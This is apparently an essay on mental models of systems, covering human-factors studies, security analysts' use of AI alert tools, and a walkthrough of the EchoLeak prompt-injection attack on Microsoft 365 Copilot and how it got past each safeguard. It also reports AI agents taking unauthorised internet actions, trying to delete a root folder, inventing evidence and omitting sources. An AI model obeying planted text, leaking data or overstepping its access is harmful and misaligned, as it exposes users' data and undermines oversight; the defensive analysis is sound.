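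By the third round, the people without the diagram needed only 8.2 actions, about as few as the people with it. They had learned equally good procedures by trial and error. That method works well on a panel where pressing a wrong button does no harm. A security team can use trial and error on a test system, but it can't let an agent repeatedly delete live firewall logs to learn when the agent will do so.

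The participants' comments suggest that the diagram helped people infer how to work the panel. Those who had it explained their actions by where the power was going. One pressed a firing button before turning on the power, to see whether the accumulators still held a charge, which was sensible but didn't work. Those without the diagram tried combinations in order or worked from left to right. Some suspected that the experimenters were changing the rules, and one said "it seems totally random", although the panel followed fixed rules throughout. Each group had only five people, but their stated reasons fit the large difference in the number of actions.

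### Relevance and depth

Kieras and Bovair concluded that knowledge of a system's internals is useful when it lets the user infer how to operate the system, given the goal and the basic operations available. Such knowledge can be superficial and incomplete. They wrote that its depth is "nowhere near as important" as its relevance to the inference.

On this view, a device model helps little when the device is very simple or the operator has practised the procedure well. The pilot who planned to disconnect the autothrottle without knowing why had a good procedure and didn't need to infer anything. A device model helps most when someone has to deal with an unfamiliar device, find a fault, pursue a new goal or reconstruct a forgotten procedure. Kieras and Bovair also warned that people can misunderstand the model they learn, and that the model of a very complex system may be too complex to be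 worth learning.

In the first experiment, the diagram group learned both the connections and some of the reasons for them, so relevance was not separated from depth. Kieras (1984) separated the two in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, with 30 people who had to work out the procedures for themselves. Some learned only what was connected to what, with the *Star Trek* names replaced by neutral ones such as "pulser". Others studied the invented physics of the phasers, including a matter-antimatter reaction and rings of stored energy, and had to pass a test on it, but did not learn where the controls were along the path of the power.

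| What participants learned beforehand | Mean number of actions tried |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the inside | 24.3 |
| The physics, without the controls | 17.7 |
| The connections, with neutral names | 6.3 |
| The connections, with the *Star Trek* explanation | 6.3 |

Knowing the connections cut the number of actions by about three-quarters, and also explaining the parts didn't reduce it further. Explaining the parts may have helped slightly on its own, but with five people in each of the first two groups, the difference between 24.3 and 17.7 actions could be chance.

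Kieras also wrote a program that worked out the procedures from a list of connections and 59 general rules. Its pattern of pauses resembled that of some participants. Others paused very little, especially towards the end. Kieras concluded that they had learned their own procedures and no longer needed to infer anything.

### When the picture doesn't fit the task

Training that suits one task can be worse for another. In *Design of Graphic Displays in Computerized Systems*, Bennett (1985) had students identify a sound by comparing it with others in a computerised collection. In training, some students saw the collection as a grid with one box for each sound. Others saw a row of boxes for pitch and another for loudness. Everyone then switched to a display with only letters and numbers, so any effect of the pictures had to come from what the students remembered.

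When sounds varied in pitch and loudness, students who had trained on the grid were faster, taking 89 seconds in the later trials compared with 104 for the other students. In a further experiment, the sounds also varied in length, which a flat grid cannot show, and the students trained on the grid were slower. This difference disappeared when students trained with both pictures.

A more direct challenge came from Virginia Tech twenty years after the original study. Staderman (2003), in *Communicating expertise in system operation and fault diagnosis to non-experts*, put the phaser panel on a computer screen and gave each of 50 students one of five displays. In each trial, they had to find which of seven listed procedures would work. Students who saw only the panel did best, with 25.6 seconds and 2.55 wrong attempts per trial. Staderman had expected a diagram next to the panel to help, but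 students who saw both were the slowest, at 34.2 seconds, and made 3.28 wrong attempts. Adding arrows to the panel to point out the steps didn't help either.

Staderman suggests several reasons. The screen with both pictures was cluttered, and many students never connected the diagram with the panel. The task was also easy, since anyone could go down the list until something worked, and the students didn't have to remember anything a week later. Kieras and Bovair, by contrast, made their participants pass a quiz on the diagram and took the diagram away before the tests.

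Another problem is that two of the seven procedures involve setting the selector to one accumulator and then pressing the other's firing button. According to Kieras and Bovair's diagram, this can't work, but in Staderman's study each of the two was the right answer in about a tenth of the trials. Students who reasoned from the original diagram would have tried them last.

The size of the effect is uncertain because Staderman's main statistical tests treat the 250 trials in each group as independent, although they came from only ten people. The result still fits the original conclusion fairly well, since students who can work through a list have little need to infer anything. It is also a reason not to assume that analysts will use a diagram just because it has been added to their screen.

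### Six facts about an AI agent

Defenders can likewise ask what any fact about an AI system would let them predict. The table applies Kieras and Bovair's criterion to six facts about an agent built on a language model. Its answers are based on reasoning alone, not on an experiment with defenders.

| Fact | What a defender can predict from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model has 80 layers, or successive stages of computation | Nothing about how it will treat a particular email | Its behaviour |
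| The software draws the output at random from the model's probabilities | A request that failed once may succeed on another try | How often it will succeed |
| Outside text enters the same stream as instructions | Anyone who can get text in front of the model can try to steer it | Whether the model will go along with it |
| The agent's credentials reach certain systems | Which systems it could damage | Whether it will damage them |
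| The training data end at a certain date | The model won't know about a software flaw published later, unless someone supplies the information | Whether it will admit this or make something up |
| The model's stated reasons may not match the computation behind its decision | Its account of one action may be a poor guide to the next | The actual cause |

The last fact comes from research that *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reviews. In that research, models' explanations sometimes systematically failed to describe what determined their decisions.

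The layer count is the most technical item in the table but the least useful to a defender, because two models with 80 layers may treat the same phishing email quite differently, depending on their training. It would be useful to an engineer who has to work out how much memory the model needs.

A language model differs from the phaser panel because its outputs are randomly sampled, so the same request can produce different results. Kieras's program was written on the assumption that pressing a button a second time changes nothing. Some participants still pressed again, which was pointless on that panel, but repeating a request is a reasonable strategy for someone attacking a language model. Suppose the patching agent deletes the firewall logs in 1% of runs when someone slips in a request to do so, and that the runs are independent. A team that tests it 20 times has a 0.99²⁰, or about 82%,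 chance of seeing no deletions. Over 500 such requests, the chance of at least one deletion is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. An operator who knows about sampling will therefore not take 20 clean tests as proof that the agent won't delete the logs.

The facts about outside text and credentials are most useful together, because they describe connections. Suppose the patching agent reads a vendor's release notes on the web before it installs an update. The path then looks like this:

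release notes → model's context → agent's commands → every file the agent can change, including the firewall logs

An administrator who follows the path can predict that anyone who can edit the release notes may be able to get the logs deleted, even if no one has seen such an attack before. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, points out that planted text could also reach an agent in a document or a message from another agent.

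Someone who knows only that the agent takes requests from the IT team would probably miss this. Knowing the path also lets an operator see where to block it. Credentials matter even without an attacker, since an agent that can delete a company's database may do so by mistake, as a later section describes.

### The part that has no diagram

The short phaser diagram was all the operator needed to work out whether the phasers would fire, given the positions of the controls and the broken part. A trained network has no short diagram from which its behaviour can be worked out. An administrator can draw the model as a box between the release notes and the agent's commands, but the drawing can't show whether the model will follow an instruction hidden in the notes. Kieras and Bovair's warning about very complex systems seems to apply to what is inside the box.

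This objection is right about the model, but it doesn't apply to the system around the model. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026), a position paper on defences against prompt injection, argues that designing security for the whole system is valuable mainly because it gives people a structured way to analyse an agent. The paper also accepts that ordinary code can't make every security decision. Some decisions require the user, and others require a learned model. An attacker may be able to manipulate that model, so the system should strictly limit what it can see and decide.

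Even a precise analysis of the connections leaves gaps. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives formal definitions for agents in which the attacker writes the untrusted text but can't change the plan or the trusted inputs. Even if injected text can't trigger tool calls, it can still corrupt the model's answers, which may depend on any secret in the query. The analysis also excludes search engines run by the attacker, who would see the agent's queries and any user data in them. An administrator whose agent uses the web would have to add that path to the drawing.

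The drawing also has to be correct. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* mentions an incident report from Anthropic on tests of unreleased models without their usual cyber safeguards. The models took unauthorised actions on the live internet in test environments that were connected to it, in some cases because of a misconfiguration. Anyone who believed such an environment was sealed off would have made the wrong prediction, however well they understood the models.

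A rough idea of how training shapes a model might still help defenders, even if it falls far short of a diagram. *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026) describes a one-week exercise at a Finnish university in which first-year students trained small language models in their web browsers. Before and after the exercise, the students wrote down why such models sometimes produce nonsense, and the researchers sorted the explanations into eight categories. This measures how students explain errors, not whether they can predict them. Applying Kieras and Bovair's criterion would also have required showing the students new inputs and asking what the model would do.

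Interpretability tools, which read a model's activations, are meant to supply some of the missing diagram. A later section covers whether they improve predictions. Without them, a defender who wants to know how likely the model is to obey the hidden sentence has to try the sentence many times on a test system, much as the participants without a diagram had to experiment with the phaser panel.

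## Security analysts and the AI tools that sort their alerts

Security analysts learn how their tools work mostly by using them, like the people who had to work the phaser panel without a diagram. Many of these tools are detectors, programs that sort files, network traffic or log entries into malicious and harmless. Some detectors are learned systems, and others follow rules, looking for patterns that someone has written down, such as a string of bytes from known malware. An analyst with a good mental model of a detector could predict which attacks it will miss and which harmless events it will flag.

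In *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners, recruited between November 2021 and September 2022, about both kinds of detector. Seven were managers, only two were analysts, and the rest were engineers, developers, researchers and a penetration tester. Fourteen had used or designed learned tools. They generally wanted such tools to supplement rules, not replace them. One researcher estimated that rules handle more than 90% of detection in industry.

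The participants' main complaint about learned detectors was false alarms. One manager said that customers who find the rate annoying will immediately throw the product out. Missed attacks worried the participants less, because every tool misses some and another tool may catch them. The participants therefore had a general idea of how learned detectors go wrong, but an analyst can't use that to work out which of today's alerts are false.

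### Why a written rule can still surprise people

One engineer found rules easier to understand because an analyst can trace an alert back to the rule that caused it. Others disagreed. Rules become complicated, and the person who reads the alert is often not the person who wrote the rule. According to one manager, people faced with a puzzling alert ask "Who wrote the signature?" and go looking for the author. (A signature is a rule that describes a known attack.)

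A researcher who worked with both kinds of detector checked them in much the same way, by running them on historical data and looking for false alarms. Reading a rule isn't enough to know how often harmless traffic on a particular network will match it. Similarly, the flight computer surprised the pilots in the 737 simulator even though engineers had written all of its rules.

An analyst's knowledge of a detector also goes out of date. The manager quoted above estimated that even the best people's signatures last 30 to 90 days, and that a learned model lasts at least 90 days and perhaps six months.

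Only four of the 18 named resistance to attack as an important factor in choosing a tool. Some thought that rules were easier to evade because an attacker can send a lot of traffic and work out what gets through, and that evading a learned detector takes mathematical knowledge. This seems too optimistic, because an attacker who can see which files get through can also probe a learned detector by trial and error. Such probing makes the detector's behavior harder to predict, since its error rate on last month's data is a poor guide to how it will handle inputs chosen to get past it.

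### Two uses for an explanation

Mink and colleagues also showed participants four ways a tool might explain a verdict: the features that most affected the verdict, a confidence score, similar past cases, and the history of the file or address. Between 14 and 16 of the 18 participants thought each would help.

Ten participants wanted explanations so they could check the model. A developer, for example, could use one to find out whether the model had learned the wrong features. Nine wanted to understand the event itself, such as what the attacker was doing. None of these nine mentioned confidence scores for this purpose, since a score doesn't describe the attack.

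Suppose a tool flags a file because it contacts a server that attackers are known to use. An analyst can use that explanation to investigate the event by looking for other machines that have contacted the same server. The analyst can also use it to check the tool by asking whether it would still flag the file if the attackers moved to a new server. If it would not, the analyst has foreseen a missed attack. Only the question about the new server tests whether the analyst can predict what the tool will do.

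Some participants worried that explanations could do harm. An engineer said a wrong explanation might persuade an analyst that a real attack was a false alarm.

### Six Navy analysts and a flood of false alarms

In an earlier study, *An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning Based Tools*, Oesch, Bridges and colleagues (2020) watched six US Navy analysts use two real machine-learning tools on a large, isolated test network. The analysts had no clear mental model of how the tools arrived at their scores, so they mistrusted or misused the tools. The researchers found no correlation between performance and either education or years of experience. With only six people, however, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 to be distinguishable from chance, so experience may still have helped considerably.

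*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts cope with a stream of mostly worthless alerts, citing *99% False Positives*, a 2022 interview study of security alarms by the Oxford researchers Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic. Analysts suppress whole classes of alerts, skim by severity and rely too heavily on the tool's severity scores, which creates blind spots that attackers can exploit.

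Even a good tool will produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large SOC where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. At that rate, 10,000 alerts would include about one real attack. A tool that catches 99% of real attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless alerts would almost certainly flag that attack, along with about 100 harmless alerts. An analyst who predicts that every flag is a false alarm would be right 99% of the time but would miss the attack.

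### Learning a tool's mistakes at work

Analysts can't learn what mistakes a tool makes if they don't use it. Slavova and Zhauniarovich (2025), in *We Really Need the Help of AI*, interviewed six analysts, six data scientists and three leaders in the cybersecurity department of a large international financial organisation. The department had AI tools, some built by its own data scientists, but analysts made little use of them. Slavova and Zhauniarovich attribute this to distrust of the outputs, models that were hard to interpret, worries about jobs and poor channels for feedback.

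Poor feedback probably also makes it harder for analysts to learn from the mistakes they do notice. An analyst who finds a wrong verdict and can't easily discuss it with the developers may never learn whether the error was a one-off or will recur with every similar alert. The study covered only one organisation, though, and the researchers chose their subject after an informal poll there suggested low use.

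*Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 248 people who work in security operations centers and interviewed 24. Participants were willing to accept explanations from a less accurate tool if the explanations seemed relevant and came with evidence. During triage, when they decide quickly which alerts deserve attention, most cared more about a short summary and the next steps than about the model's internals. One analyst said extra information would save time even if it was only 60% accurate, and that analysts would "figure out those times with experience with the tool".

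This is plausible only if the analyst later learns when the tool was wrong and its mistakes follow a recognisable pattern. In a SOC, an analyst who investigates a false alarm learns that it was false, but one who follows the tool's advice and dismisses a real attack may not find out until much later.

Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, analysed 892 posts about language models in security operations centres, nearly all from one large cybersecurity forum on Reddit. Posts about the models' reliability were overwhelmingly negative (55 negative, 3 positive). Posts were more favourable about what the models could do (174 positive, 97 negative) and about their speed (54 positive, 10 negative). Many posters evidently found the models useful without trusting them.

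The distrust came largely from trying the models out. One poster invented a name for a piece of malware and asked a model about it, and the model described the imaginary malware. This test is easy and rather good, because it shows that a fluent description isn't evidence that the malware exists. The poster can apply that lesson to names nobody has tried yet.

Posters disagree about how much effort checking takes. One analyst reported that triage time had fallen from about 45 minutes to under two. Another said their team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting the model as dealing with incidents. Among posts that described active use, 28% concerned scripts and database queries and 26% reports, compared with 18% for triage and incident response. Nath and colleagues suggest that people adopt the models mainly for work they can control and check easily. The researchers could not verify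 anyone's job, and people with a bad experience may be more likely to post about it.

Analysts have traditionally learned their trade by handling routine alerts. If language models take over that work, it is unclear how new analysts will get the experience they need to notice when a model is wrong.

### A year with an AI companion

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* gives a much closer view of how analysts deal with a tool's mistakes. Two doctoral students worked as analysts in a university SOC for fourteen months and built an AI agent, the Companion, which gathered evidence about an alert and drafted the report. It could read the SOC's systems but not change them. In the last four months, the researchers offered it to experienced colleagues, who chose when to use it. The researchers compared the Companion's drafts with the final reports on 108 tickets from six analysts.

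Analysts kept at least part of the draft text in 91% of tickets, but kept the verdict in only 67% and the recommendation in 69%. They often used the evidence but made the decision themselves.

Of the 40 alerts the Companion called uncertain, analysts closed 26 as harmless. Fifteen of these disagreements came from the same rule, which looks for web addresses typical of a service that connects private computers to the internet through a "tunnel". Such connections may look suspicious in isolation, but students at this university often set them up. The analysts knew this, but none of the Companion's tools provided that information.

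An analyst who has noticed the pattern can predict that the Companion will probably hesitate over the next tunnel alert too. To predict this, the analyst only needs to know what information the model lacks, not its weights. The researchers did not ask the analysts for such predictions, so nobody knows how many could have made them.

Other mistakes would have been harder to foresee. In one draft, the model made up a suspicious web domain that fit the format described in the alert but appeared in neither the alert nor any of the lookups. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the domain had come from. Another alert linked to a known malware sample as background reading, and the draft treated the sample as if it were on the affected computer.

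At first, analysts were reluctant to accept the Companion's written account of what it had looked up, and one insisted on repeating the lookups by hand. The researchers then had the software attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted. Analysts' use of the Companion rose from almost no tickets in the first four weeks to nearly half in the last four weeks on record, although the researchers also improved the default instructions during that time. A screenshot shows that a lookup took place and what it returned, but not whether the Companion skipped a lookup it should have made or drew a wrong conclusion from a correct page.

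Analysts could also rewrite the Companion's instructions, including the order of its investigation and the layout of its reports. Drafts produced under analysts' own instructions had a median similarity of 98% to the final reports, compared with 70% under the original instructions. The analysts had evidently learned how to get drafts they liked, though similar wording doesn't show that the drafts were correct.

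### Did the analysts rely on it too much?

Over-reliance means accepting a tool's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. The Companion's developers took the analysts' corrections as a sign that the analysts did not trust it blindly. The corrections support that reading, but they are weak evidence about the errors that analysts missed. Nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so the 72 on which the analyst and the Companion agreed could include some in which both were wrong.

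However, analysts sent the Companion a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets. Towards the end of the study, one of its heaviest users said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." The researchers gave the Companion only to analysts whom the SOC's managers considered experienced, to reduce the chance that someone would miss a wrong statement. The study therefore can't show how beginners would have coped.

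*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which recommendations with explanations sped up decisions but could lead to over-reliance. Delaying the recommendation so that people think first can reduce over-reliance, but may lead experienced analysts to ignore good advice.

### A trial of four kinds of explanation

Interviews and field studies can't separate the effect of an explanation from the effects of everything else in a SOC. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) describes a controlled trial that gave 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students simulated alerts with AI recommendations. Rajhans is a software engineering manager at Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products.

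Each participant sorted 16 alerts into real threats, harmless anomalies and false positives. Two senior analysts had checked the correct answers beforehand. The AI's recommendations came with four kinds of explanation, each used for four alerts. One kind was a confidence bar, and another was two or three sentences of reasons. A counterfactual explanation described what would change the recommendation, for example that the alert would get a lower priority if the sender's address were not on a list of known threats. Some counterfactual explanations had sliders for trying other values. A hybrid explanation showed a confidence bar and let participants open the reasons underneath.

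| Explanation | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Mental workload (0–100) | Trust score (0–100) | Decisions changed after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 | 54.2 | 12% |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 | 62.7 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 | 71.4 | 19% |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 | 77.9 | 23% |

With 96 decisions for each kind of explanation, the gap between the confidence bar and the hybrid is about 17 correct answers. The difference between the hybrid and the counterfactual was not statistically significant. The trial had no condition without an explanation, so it can't show whether any of the four is better than a verdict alone.

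Rajhans calls the trust score a measure of "trust calibration", but it comes from a questionnaire about how much people trusted the system. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the tool is, and a questionnaire alone can't show whether it does. Rajhans reports that novices sometimes accepted the written reasons uncritically, which would raise the score without making their trust better calibrated.

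The sliders came closest to testing prediction. Participants could change a value and see whether the recommendation changed, and one called counterfactuals "the clearest way to test whether the AI's logic matched my mental model". If Rajhans had asked participants to guess the result before moving the slider, the trial would have measured simulatability. Instead, the software recorded clicks and viewing times, and the main outcome was whether participants sorted the alerts correctly.

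### A trial of showing people less

Singh and colleagues tested a tool that selects which data about an alert to show. They trained it on investigations by simulated analysts because they lacked records from real ones. None of the 13 participants was a SOC analyst, and only one had used an intrusion detection system before.

Each participant classified four alerts with all the data, four with only the tool's selection, and four with a selection they could change. A display showed how strongly each item of data counted for or against each type of attack, but did not recommend an answer.

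| What participants saw | Correct | Time per alert | Confidence in own answer | Trust in explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the data | 65.4% | 187 s | 79.9% | 5.23 |
| The tool's selection | 86.5% | 142 s | 84.6% | 4.95 |
| A selection they could change | 65.4% | 183 s | 79.6% | 4.94 |

The tool's selection raised the number of correct answers from 34 to 45 out of 52. Seven of the 11 extra correct answers came from alerts that the researchers had picked as difficult false positives. None of the 13 participants got these right with all the data, and seven did with the selection. Each person saw only one such alert per condition, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on a few alerts.

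The changeable selection always came last, so participants may have been tired by then. They also had little basis for deciding which extra data to request. Experienced analysts might make better use of the option.

Participants did much better with the tool's selection than with all the data, but they trusted the explanations slightly less. The small difference in trust may be due to chance, but it is a reason not to use trust as a substitute for performance. Participants rated explanations in all three conditions, so this trial didn't compare having explanations with having none either.

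Neither trial had participants predict when the tool would be wrong. This omission seems normal in the field. Ndichu and colleagues recommend measures for evaluating each kind of alert-screening tool, among them missed attacks, ranking quality, investigation time, invented statements and mental workload. None of them tests whether an analyst can foresee the tool's errors. Researchers could easily add such a measure by asking participants how likely the tool is to get an alert wrong before showing them its verdict.

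### Relying well without foreseeing errors

People rely well on a tool if they accept its output when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. They can do this even if they cannot predict its errors.

A hypothetical tool sorts 100 alerts into attacks and harmless events and gets ten wrong. It is wrong about seven of the eight alerts that concern tunnels and three of the other 92.

One analyst, the checker, investigates every alert after seeing the verdict. The checker catches eight of the ten errors but overrules two correct verdicts. A second analyst, the forecaster, knows about the tunnel problem. The forecaster reverses all eight tunnel verdicts, which corrects seven and makes one wrong, and accepts the rest without investigating. Both get 96 correct answers.

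Before each verdict appears, a colleague asks both analysts how likely the tool is to be wrong. The checker knows only that the tool is wrong one time in ten. The forecaster knows its error rate for tunnels and its error rate for everything else. The last column uses the Brier score from the first section. Lower scores are better.

| Analyst | Alerts investigated | Correct answers | Forecast that the tool will be wrong | Brier score |
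|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | 100 | 96 | 10% every time | 0.090 |
| Forecaster | 0 | 96 | 87.5% for tunnels, 3.3% for the rest | 0.038 |

The checker and the forecaster would get the same score in a trial that counted only correct decisions. But the forecaster predicts errors much better than the checker, whose predictions are no better than the base rate.

The difference shows when something changes. If the log system fails, the checker can't investigate, has to accept every verdict, and drops to 90 correct answers, while the forecaster stays at 96. But suppose the vendor fixes the tunnel problem without telling anyone. The tool now gets 97 alerts right, but the forecaster still reverses all eight tunnel verdicts and gets only 89. The checker would notice that the tunnel verdicts had become correct.

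### Is good reliance enough?

There is a good case that reliance matters more than prediction in practice. A SOC needs correct decisions about alerts, and it matters little whether an analyst predicted a mistake or caught it a minute later. Checking also works on errors without a pattern, such as the invented domain, and it keeps working when the vendor changes the model. One manager who spoke to Mink and colleagues had yet to find a tool whose alerts didn't need investigating. On this view, developers should make verdicts easy to check, as the Companion's screenshots did, and not worry much about whether analysts can predict them.

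This argument would be close to decisive if checking every alert took no time, but it does, and saving time is the main reason for having the tool. Analysts who check only some verdicts have to choose which ones, and choosing well requires some idea of where the tool is likely to be wrong. Another manager in the same interviews suggested investigating by hand whenever the tool's confidence is below 70%. That rule works only if most of the tool's errors are among its low-confidence verdicts, which is itself a prediction about its behaviour.

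Some tools, such as the filters Ndichu and colleagues describe, remove alerts before they reach the analysts' queue. If a filter removes an alert about a real attack, analysts never see it and can't overrule the filter. Whoever sets up the filter has to anticipate which attacks it might miss, or at least arrange for someone to inspect a sample of the alerts it discards.

AI agents that can change systems pose a harder problem. A bad run by the Companion only wasted some of the analysts' time, but the patching agent can delete the firewall logs before anyone reviews its decision, unless a person has to approve each action first.

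## How engineers pictured attacks on AI, and the email that could make Copilot leak data

A learned system's behavior is harder to predict when an attacker chooses its inputs. The person responsible for the system then needs some idea of where an attacker could act and how the system would respond.

Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, asked 15 people who worked on machine learning systems to draw how they pictured attacks on AI. The study came out in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, so it records what practitioners believed before they had to worry about language model agents.

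### Fifteen drawings

The participants worked for European companies with fewer than 200 employees, mostly start-ups, in fields such as healthcare, retail and cybersecurity. Two multinationals had declined to take part after internal risk assessments. Of the 14 participants who returned a questionnaire, nine had a doctorate and 12 had attended lectures or seminars on machine learning, but only six had a similar background in security.

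In interviews of about 40 minutes, participants described one of their projects and sketched its pipeline, meaning the steps from collecting data through training to use. They then marked where an attacker might interfere. Afterwards the interviewers described some attacks from the research literature and asked how these would apply to the project. Four common ones are:

- **Poisoning:** the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns something wrong.
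- **Evasion:** the attacker alters an input so that the finished model misclassifies it.
- **Membership inference:** the attacker works out from the model's outputs whether a particular record was in its training data.
- **Model stealing:** the attacker sends the model many inputs and trains a copy on the answers.

An attacker can often do all of these through the system's normal inputs and outputs, without breaking into anything.

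### "Only if you break in"

The first main finding was that participants mixed attacks on machine learning with ordinary security problems. One participant from a healthcare company said that membership inference could happen "only if you break in" and log in to the company's computer. A colleague started reasoning about evasion and ended up talking about which keys the company used. In machine learning, a "backdoor" is a hidden pattern that triggers an output of the attacker's choice, but another participant who heard the word thought of malicious Python modules.

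Some of this thinking is harmless, since breaking into a server is one way to steal a model. But engineers are wrong to assume that an attacker has to break in. One participant thought that anyone trying to poison the company's model would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure, but an attacker could have poisoned it through the data that users upload.

Participants also took attacks on learning less seriously. Thirteen of the 15 named an ordinary defence such as encryption or passwords, and the other two named none. Eight named a practice that makes attacks on learning harder, such as having people check the data, but they often did this to improve the model and hadn't thought of it as a defence. Seven doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability to attack the model, and four thought defending against such attacks was someone else's responsibility. Five didn't mention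 attacks on learning until the interviewer asked.

The doubters may have had a point, because harmful attacks of this kind may still have been rare. But one participant who worked in cybersecurity had already seen criminals exploit gaps in AI systems for semi-automated fraud, probably without knowing that researchers had a name for it.

The second main finding was that participants thought about whole workflows, whereas most academic research studies one model at a time. Eleven presented their project as a sequence of steps, six mentioned several uses of machine learning or several pipelines, and five described the larger system around them. Thinking this way helps in working out where an outsider's data enters and where it goes. But a broad view can also be vague. When the interviewers asked one participant to specify a threat, the participant answered, "It's like everywhere. Internal threats,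 external threats."

Bieringer and colleagues collected beliefs and didn't compare them with later incidents, so the study can't show whether any participant would have foreseen a particular attack. The researchers' own list of nine kinds of attack also left out prompt injection, an omission that is obvious today. The closest kind on the list was adversarial reprogramming, in which a specially altered input makes a model do a task it wasn't intended for, such as getting a classifier of cats and dogs to sort digits. One participant, who worked in computer linguistics, came closer in practice. Their company made little use of generated text because of "potential adversarial behavior".

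### What developers and security teams now expect

Many developers of AI agents now know about prompt injection. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 developers at IBM, all of whom had already worked on the risks of an agent and were therefore probably more aware of them than most. One, whose agent handled bank transactions, wanted to protect "every step" from prompt injection. Another said that an agent can violate the rules in its prompt, so "the constraints [to the agent] are not really constraints". (One developer's agent had alarmed the cybersecurity team by trying to find and delete the root folder. The next section covers harm without an attacker.)

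Some of these developers thought in terms of data flows. One described an agent with access to a sales database and Google Search. If the database held confidential data that Google wasn't approved to receive, the agent would never use the two together. If ordinary code enforces that rule, it holds even when the model follows an injected instruction.

Responsibility was a problem, as it had been in the start-ups. Fifteen of the 35 said they had limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or that they saw as outside their job. One developer's agent depended on a tool with a vulnerability that was "not a priority" for the team that had built the tool. An attack can pass through several components, each of which looks safe to the people in charge of it.

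Security teams disagree about which systems are exposed. In the interviews Thurner and colleagues conducted from January 2025 to April 2026, one analyst said no reliable defence against prompt injection existed yet. One engineer rated the risk as high for publicly accessible models and lower for private ones, but a red teamer objected that a model on the company's own server "is still a target for attackers".

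Almost all participants thought that hosting a model on company premises easily solves data leakage. Private hosting does keep data from the model's vendor, but a privately hosted assistant that reads incoming mail still reads text from strangers, and if its answers can load images from the web, data can still get out.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a private assistant in this sense, because only an organisation's own people can use it. To answer an employee's question, Copilot searches company data in the person's mailbox, files and Teams chats, and puts the passages that seem relevant into the model's context along with the question.

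In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, a company that sells protection for AI applications, found that an outsider could use this process to extract internal data by sending an employee an email. They named the vulnerability EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the company's own account. When the employee later asked Copilot about an everyday subject, its search could bring up the stranger's email together with internal documents. Text in the email could then lead the model to include sensitive information in the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser would automatically request the image, sending the information to the attacker. The employee didn't have to click on anything, but did have to ask Copilot a question that brought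 up the email.

Anything in the model's context could leak this way, including the chat history. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Researchers demonstrated the attack, but Microsoft knew of no customer it had been used against.

Microsoft had anticipated the danger and given Copilot several safeguards, but each relied on a false assumption. Ravia describes these safeguards, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses them in more detail.

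| Safeguard | Purpose | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Only employees can use Copilot | Keep outsiders from instructing it | Outsiders can't put text in front of the model. In fact, they can send email |
| A classifier checks incoming text for prompt injection | Keep malicious instructions away from the model | Such instructions look as if they are meant for an AI. The email read like a request to the employee |
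| A filter removes links and images that point outside the company | Keep answers from carrying data out | The filter recognises every way of writing a link. It missed a less common notation |
| The browser loads images only from approved addresses | Block requests to an attacker's server | Approved addresses lead only to safe places. One Microsoft service passed requests on to other sites |
| Copilot names the sources of its answers | Let the employee notice a suspicious source | The model names every source that influenced the answer. The email could make it leave one out |

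The filter and the list of approved addresses are ordinary web software and failed in ordinary ways. The classifier had a harder task. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a test of two other injection classifiers on pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in only one clause, which in one of the emails claimed some authority. The classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the two versions apart, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

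A series of safeguards can also look stronger than it is. Suppose three filters each stop 95% of attempts. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of passing each filter, only 1 in 8,000 (0.05³) would pass all three. But an attacker who can test the filters one at a time needs about 20 attempts on average to get past each, or about 60 in total. And a filter that doesn't recognise some notation will miss every attack written in it.

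Aim's researchers also improved their attack in stages. The first version required the employee to click a link, a later one required accepting an invitation to a website, and the final version required neither.

### Which mental model would have foreseen it?

Knowing how the network works inside would have helped least. Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and even someone who understood that model completely would not have learned from it that the link filter had a hole. Aim's researchers found the flaw without access to GPT-4's weights, which are not public, and without knowing how Copilot's search worked. That same month, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) drew a similar lesson from Microsoft's own tests: "You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system". Computing gradients here means using a model's weights to calculate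 which changes to an input would most affect the output.

A model's internals may still help to catch an injection as it happens. TaskTracker, a research tool from Microsoft, checks the model's activations for signs that outside text has diverted the model from its task, but it does not predict attacks.

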